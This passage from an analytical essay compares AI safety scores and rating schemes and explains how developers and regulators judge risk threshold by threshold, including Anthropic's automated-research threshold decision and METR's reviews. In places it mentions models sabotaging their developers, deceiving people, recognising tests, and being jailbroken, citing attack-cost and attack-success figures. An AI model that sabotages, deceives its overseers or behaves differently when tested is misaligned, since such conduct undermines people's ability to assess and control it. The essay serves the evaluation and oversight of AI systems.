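The current harms domain includes records of real harm, such as lawsuits over suicides. xAI received an F there after reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of minors. Including such records makes the grade more relevant, but it means nobody can use the same incidents to test whether the grade predicts harm. A proper test would need incidents from after 3 June, when evidence collection ended.

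### Checking promises one by one

SaferAI, a nonprofit, rates the safety frameworks in which companies say how they will manage catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria. Unlike the Future of Life Institute, they published the reason for each of the 780 scores, along with quotations and advice on how to improve, so a company that thinks a score is unfair can point to text the raters missed.

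Anthropic had the highest total, at 34%, and Cohere the lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice of any of the 12 on each criterion:

| Dimension | Median company | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
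| Governing risks | 20% | 75% |
| Total | 18% | 51% |

This is a very useful comparison, because it separates what companies could copy tomorrow from what nobody has worked out yet. Most companies could improve their governance just by doing what another company already does. The best combined score for analysing risks is only 28%, partly because no company does well at stating how much risk it will accept. (The total of 51% is the plain average of the four dimensions, so they appear to have equal weight.)

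The criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Borrowing them is better justified here than for AIRA-F, because those industries have decades of experience with accidents. But Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural for such a young field. They also say that scoring involves subjective judgment, that they check whether a commitment is present, not how good it is, and that companies may not do what their documents promise. A company could therefore raise its score by rewriting a document without making its AI any safer.

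### Missing evidence in the AI Pluralism Index

The AI Pluralism Index (AIPI) rates how much people affected by AI can influence its development. It isn't a safety score, but it handles missing evidence better than the safety scores do. *Measuring What Matters: The AI Pluralism Index* (Mushkani, 2026) averages four equally weighted pillars: participation, inclusivity, transparency and accountability. Companies get credit only for practices that leave a public record, and press releases don't count.

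Mushkani calculates each score in three ways. The lowest version treats missing evidence as a zero, the middle one ignores it, and the highest treats it as full marks. If K is the middle score and c is the share of indicators with evidence, and that share is the same in every pillar, the range is:

Lowest = K × c, and highest = K × c + (1 − c)

OpenAI had a middle score of 0.32, with evidence on about 40% of indicators and a resulting range of roughly 0.13 to 0.73. Anthropic had a middle score of 0.20, with evidence on about 28% and a range of roughly 0.06 to 0.78. The ranges overlap so much that almost any order is possible, despite OpenAI's higher middle score. For purchasing decisions, Mushkani recommends using the lowest score and setting a minimum for each pillar.

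The Future of Life Institute could publish the same kind of range. Four of the nine companies it assessed did not return the survey, so it is often unclear whether they lack a safety practice or just haven't disclosed it.

AIPI also differs from the Future of Life Institute's index in how it treats incidents. AIPI gives a company credit for accountability if it discloses an incident and publishes a detailed account of what went wrong, whereas serious incidents have lowered companies' grades for current harms in the Institute's index. The same incident could therefore raise a company's AIPI score and lower its grade in the index. Both approaches are defensible, because a company's record of harm and its honesty about that harm both matter.

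### How far the scores agree

Agreement between scores means little if they share evidence, and many do. The Future of Life Institute uses HELM Safety and the Center for AI Safety's benchmarks as evidence on current harms. It takes its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, which also supplied evidence, although the institute's own reviewers do the grading. It is therefore unsurprising that Anthropic leads both ratings of frameworks. SaferAI gave Anthropic 34%, which looks like a failing grade, but the institute's reviewers later gave it a respectable B−. The assessments covered different versions of the framework, but most of the gap probably comes from the different grading scales.

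FAR.AI's leaderboard is a fairer comparison, since it appeared after the institute had stopped collecting evidence. Both rankings put Anthropic and OpenAI above Google, and Google above xAI. With four companies, a random ranking would match FAR.AI's order one time in 12, so the agreement is encouraging but not strong evidence. However, the institute puts Google close behind OpenAI and far ahead of xAI, while FAR.AI found that Google's model was nearly as cheap to attack as xAI's and that OpenAI's cost at least 45 times as much to attack as Google's. A customer worried about misuse would make a different choice depending on which score they read.

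Newer results from Gray Swan are consistent with FAR.AI's. In Gray Swan's test of safeguards against chemical weapons requests, a single attack attempt had a 5.7% chance of succeeding against Google's Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4% chance against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

HELM Safety and AILuminate have few models in common. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest on HELM's HarmBench and was rated Very Good on AILuminate, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini scored lower on HarmBench and were both rated Good. These results are consistent, but they cover only three models, and MLCommons tested a later version of the Claude model than the one in HELM.

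AIPI and the Future of Life Institute rate six companies in common, and their rankings of these companies have a correlation of about 0.7. OpenAI and Anthropic take the top two places in both, in opposite order. Mistral is last of the six in the institute's ranking but roughly level with Google in AIPI. With only six companies, a correlation of this size could easily arise by chance, and two scores that measure different attributes shouldn't agree perfectly anyway.

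The table compares all seven scores on the points that matter for a bespoke one. A dash means that there is no known result.

| Score | Construct stated | Weights justified | Uncertainty given | Structure tested | Outcome tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety | Partly, as six kinds of risk | Equal, without a stated reason | – | By outsiders, who found that HarmBench mixes several tendencies | – |
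| AILuminate | Yes, for 12 hazards in English chat | Every violating response counts equally | In words, with broad grades | – | – |
| Artificial Analysis Safety Index | Yes, narrowly | A reason for favouring refusals | – | Plotted against capability | – |
| FAR.AI's leaderboard | Yes, as an attacker's cost | No weights needed | Lower limits for two models | Not needed for a single quantity | – |
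| Future of Life Institute's index | Yes, as six domains of company practice | Equal domains, with indicators left to reviewers | Limitations in words, individual grades confidential | Most domain grades rise and fall together | No, and past incidents are an input |
| SaferAI's ratings | Yes, as the content of published frameworks | Criteria borrowed from other industries | Limitations in words, reasons for every score | – | – |
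| AIPI | Yes, but for pluralism | Equal by choice | A range for missing evidence | Its method includes correlations with other indices | – |

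## How developers and regulators decide without a total score

The large AI developers judge their own models one risk at a time. Their published safety frameworks set a threshold for each kind of catastrophe and describe how the company will respond when a model reaches it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counts twelve companies with a framework and describes the ideal threshold as a pair of measurements, one for the risk and one for the safeguard.

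For example, a company might decide that if its model gets more than 5% of novices through the hard steps of making a pathogen, its filters may let through no more than 1 in 10,000 requests for such help. If the filters can't meet that standard, the company stops development or deployment until they can. The model's truthfulness doesn't affect either number, so a strength in one area can't make up for a danger in another.

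### Anthropic's framework, step by step

Real frameworks are much less precise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers four threats:

| Threat | Threshold | What Anthropic plans to do itself | What it recommends for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use them | Keep its filters, access controls and security at least as strong as they are now | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
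| New chemical or biological weapons | The model can replace the rare specialists that a well-funded team would need | Extend those protections to more uses and warn policymakers about the likeliest routes | The same argument, but for well-funded attackers |
| Sabotage by a misaligned model | A widely trusted model could plausibly make a later catastrophe much more likely | Report the model's abilities and tendencies, the monitoring and the overall risk | A strong argument that models won't do this |
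| Automated research | Models could replace all the company's researchers, or AI doubles the pace of progress | Log and check all critical development work, and improve security, alignment tests and jailbreak tests | Strong arguments about outsiders, company insiders and the models' own goals |

For known weapons, the threat is someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree who uses a model to build one. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, so it has no preset test with a pass mark. Its staff have to choose the tests, such as comparing how far novices get with and without the model, and then judge whether the help is "significant".

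If they decide that it is, the safeguards apply. These include filters that block dangerous exchanges, rewards for outsiders who find jailbreaks, and protection against theft of the model. Anthropic then explains in a Risk Report why it believes the benefits of its models justify the remaining risk, and aims to have outside experts review these reports.

Other companies link safeguards to thresholds more directly. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, requires safeguards before release for a model with "High" capability in a tracked area such as biology, and also during development for one with "Critical" capability. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls for a safety case before the external launch of a model that reaches a "critical capability level". A safety case is a structured argument that the risk is acceptable.

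### What system cards leave to judgment

Developers publish many of their test results in system cards, the long documents that accompany new models. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra reports results for office tasks, jailbreaks, coding tasks and Apollo Research's tests separately. Astra's severe flags in the coding tasks come to about 6 per 10,000, and someone still has to judge whether that is low enough.

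Judgment matters even more when models score near the maximum on the tests. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold for automated research, but admitted that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". According to a criticism that wunan shared on the forum LessWrong, all the AI research tests in one Anthropic system card were close to saturation. The card also included heavy users' estimates of how much AI had sped up their own work, with a median of 2 times and a mean above 3.

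Surveys like this are weak evidence. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found that the staff survey was little help in judging the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raises more basic questions about a later survey, such as what Anthropic asked and how long people spent answering.

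Composite scores, such as the overall misalignment scores from Anthropic's automated audits that Kaplan cited, are also useful for noticing that a new model behaves worse than the last one. But they would make poor thresholds, because a small rise could come from slightly more flattery or from one serious attempt at sabotage.

### The threshold Anthropic expected to cross

Anthropic's November 2026 decision about automated research also depended on a composite, but one that measures capability. A company can meet the threshold for automated research in two ways. The first is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is to "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the change and the trend likely to accelerate further.

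Doubling the rate means making two years of normal progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so an 81-fold gain in one year counts as double the rate. If computing power still triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three normal years of improvement.

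Speeding up algorithms that much takes an even larger increase in researchers' output, because they also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally:

Pace of algorithmic progress = √(labour × computing power)

Tripling the pace with the same computing power then takes nine times the labour. Staff who feel twice as productive may therefore be far from the threshold. Readers could confuse the two kinds of doubling until Anthropic revised its wording in April.

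By August the company was close to the threshold. Its public risk report said AI was making research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". But the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called exceeding 2 plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold.

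METR also made its own assessment. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing employees. Their main published measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every row of the table except the first compares progress since October 2025 with the earlier trend.

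| Basis | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's calculation from Anthropic's private August report | 1.97 times |
| Anthropic's index, METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same index with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

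METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Taken literally, that figure means AI alone would have raised the pace from 1 to about 1.7. An increase of that size can still satisfy the policy, which requires only that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling.

Anthropic's redactions prevent readers from checking most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic said the redacted information could speed up other AI developers. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR accepts no payment for its work. Its judgment is therefore worth more than a company's own. But METR depended on Anthropic for access, and it could publish its conclusions but not the most important evidence.

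Anthropic announced in a securities filing on 10 November that it had decided it met the threshold. It based this decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, said that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since the system card is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

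The practical consequences are modest. Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It also plans ambitious security projects and wants its own testers to become better at finding jailbreaks than its bug bounty participants. The policy allows but does not require the company to pause development. In its filing, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications".

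### What a total score would have added

A composite safety score could have hidden this development. Suppose a score averages ten equally weighted axes, and the one for automated research falls from 80 to 30 in a year. That fall alone lowers the total by 5 points, but if the other nine axes rise by 6 points each, the total still goes up.

The capability index was more useful because it combined many tests into one trend. Including unreleased models also helped. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with the Mythos models, and then continued at its old rate. Adding the unreleased models makes that hard to believe.

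But an index isn't enough to make the decision either. "Twice as fast" is meaningful only if a one-point gain represents the same amount of progress at every level of the index, and that is an assumption built into the scale. On another reasonable scale, a 1.9-fold acceleration could be 1.6-fold or 2.3-fold. The index also can't show whether AI or a larger budget caused the acceleration.

A strict rule requiring an observed growth rate of at least 2 would have given a different answer. The estimate of 1.9 would fall short, and the interval from 1.5 to 2.8 would leave the matter undecided. Anthropic used expectations and so got an earlier warning. This is sensible because by the time faster progress shows up in test results, the research behind it is already done.

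The drawback is that outsiders cannot tell whether the forecast was sound, because Anthropic did not name the future models it had in mind or state how much acceleration it expected. A published numerical rule would usefully supplement the company's judgment. For example, Anthropic could commit to an outside review whenever the top of the interval exceeds 2, which would have applied here.

### What official bodies ask for

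The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also treats risks separately. Signing it is one way for a company to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act, and companies that sign must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework. For each systemic risk, such as cyberattacks or loss of control, the company sets measurable tiers based on what a model can do and leaves a safety margin. Its evaluations must be reproducible, relevant to real use, and rigorous enough to bring out a model's full abilities. The Code asks for independent outside evaluations, with some exceptions.

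Companies that follow the Code have to judge whether the overall systemic risk is acceptable, as well as each separate risk. The Code has no formula for adding up the risks, so the overall decision is also a matter of judgment.

In the United States, the standards agency NIST published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, including safety, security and fairness. Organisations choose measurements for their most significant risks and document any risks they cannot measure. NIST does not tell them how much risk to tolerate.

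NIST has also designed an instrument called CoRIx, which measures whether an AI system keeps working as people expect in real settings. The output is a tree, which NIST's slides describe as "Not a single real-valued score". The top level shows several risk dimensions, with results from model testing, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system fail) and field testing below each one. The answers that users and trained annotators gave to individual questions are further down. Each branching point has a stated method for summarising the results below it.

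NIST's worked example for fairness shows how the numbers move up the tree:

| Kind of test | Users' average | Annotators' average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field testing | 0.375 | 0.533 | 0.454 |
| Red teaming | 0.875 | 0.800 | 0.838 |
| Fairness overall | – | – | 0.838, the higher of the two |

If higher numbers mean more risk, as the label "risk dimension" suggests, taking the maximum stops good field results from hiding bad red-teaming results. An average would have given 0.646. The example reports separate top-level scores for fairness (0.838), validity (0.333), safety (0.35) and accessibility (0.6).

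CoRIx still has the problems of composites, because it averages people's ratings on the lower branches as if the steps between rating levels were equal. But a reader who doubts the 0.838 can trace it back to individual users' answers. Most safety scores could be published this way with little extra work.

### Safety cases

A safety case, like those Google DeepMind calls for, must rest on evidence and applies to a particular use of a system. Stelling and colleagues list three common kinds of argument: that the model is incapable of causing a given harm, that safeguards would prevent it, or that the model is unlikely to attempt it.

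Suppose a company wants to use the invented system A as a question-answering service. Part of its case is that A cannot spend money or delete files, because it has no access to software tools. The evidence is the system's configuration and the results of attempts to get around that configuration. A's score of 20 on agent conduct doesn't affect this use. The company also argues that A rarely helps with serious harm, based partly on its 98% refusal rate.

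If the company later connects A to a payment system, the first part no longer holds and the whole case fails, but A's test results would be unchanged, and so would its total of 74. Unlike a total score, a safety case also shows what would have to go wrong for its conclusion to be false.

Anthropic has used this kind of reasoning to assess the risk of sabotage by its models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was "very low but not negligible". In a later report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) found the evidence generally clear. Anthropic expects early cases to rely mainly on what models cannot do. As models improve, it expects to need evidence from monitoring, restricted access and tests of whether the models tend to deceive people.

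The main weakness is that the developer writes the argument and may overlook a way it could fail. Evidence about a model's tendencies is also less convincing when the model can recognise a test. Outside review helps with both problems if reviewers can see the evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February report relied substantially on unpublished tests, monitoring and survey results, and that METR had seen only some of them.

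### Objections to deciding risk by risk

The most common complaint about safety frameworks is that their thresholds are vague. Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve companies they rated scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without giving any way to measure them.

Anthropic replies that nobody knows enough to set the tests in advance, and its own history supports this. Its first policy, from 2023, required tests to leave a safety buffer for a sixfold increase in scale. A year later, the company admitted that some tests were not designed to establish the buffer and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. A precise number would have been no better than the rough predictions it used instead. This uncertainty is a reason to revise numbers openly, but it doesn't explain why a company can't state how likely a catastrophe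 would have to be before it stopped.

Frameworks also leave companies a lot of discretion. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" used for major steps like pausing development, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. The November decision is evidence that discretion can favour caution, but a less careful company could use the same freedom to decide that it expected no acceleration.

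Companies can weaken their promises too. In March 2025 Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Since February 2026 it has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" on its own. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

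This argument is plausible but also convenient for a company that wants to keep developing. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* lists the commitments that still apply whatever competitors do, including existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic publishes a log of its changes with reasons, so readers can at least see what it has dropped. California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, which gives companies a reason to keep their promises but also to make them vaguer.

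The best argument for composites is that separate thresholds don't measure combined risk. Suppose a model poses four independent risks of catastrophe, each with a 1% chance per year, and the limit for each is 1%. The model stays within every limit, but the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%. The risks may also reinforce one another. Anthropic warns that automated AI research could make all the other threats develop very quickly.

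Its Risk Reports are meant to assess the overall level of risk, and the EU Code calls for a similar judgment. A typical composite safety score would not provide that assessment, because averaging refusals, truthfulness and agent conduct doesn't produce a probability of catastrophe. The four risks above can be combined because they are all probabilities of the same kind of event. But developers would first need credible estimates of those probabilities, which almost none of the tests in a system card provide.
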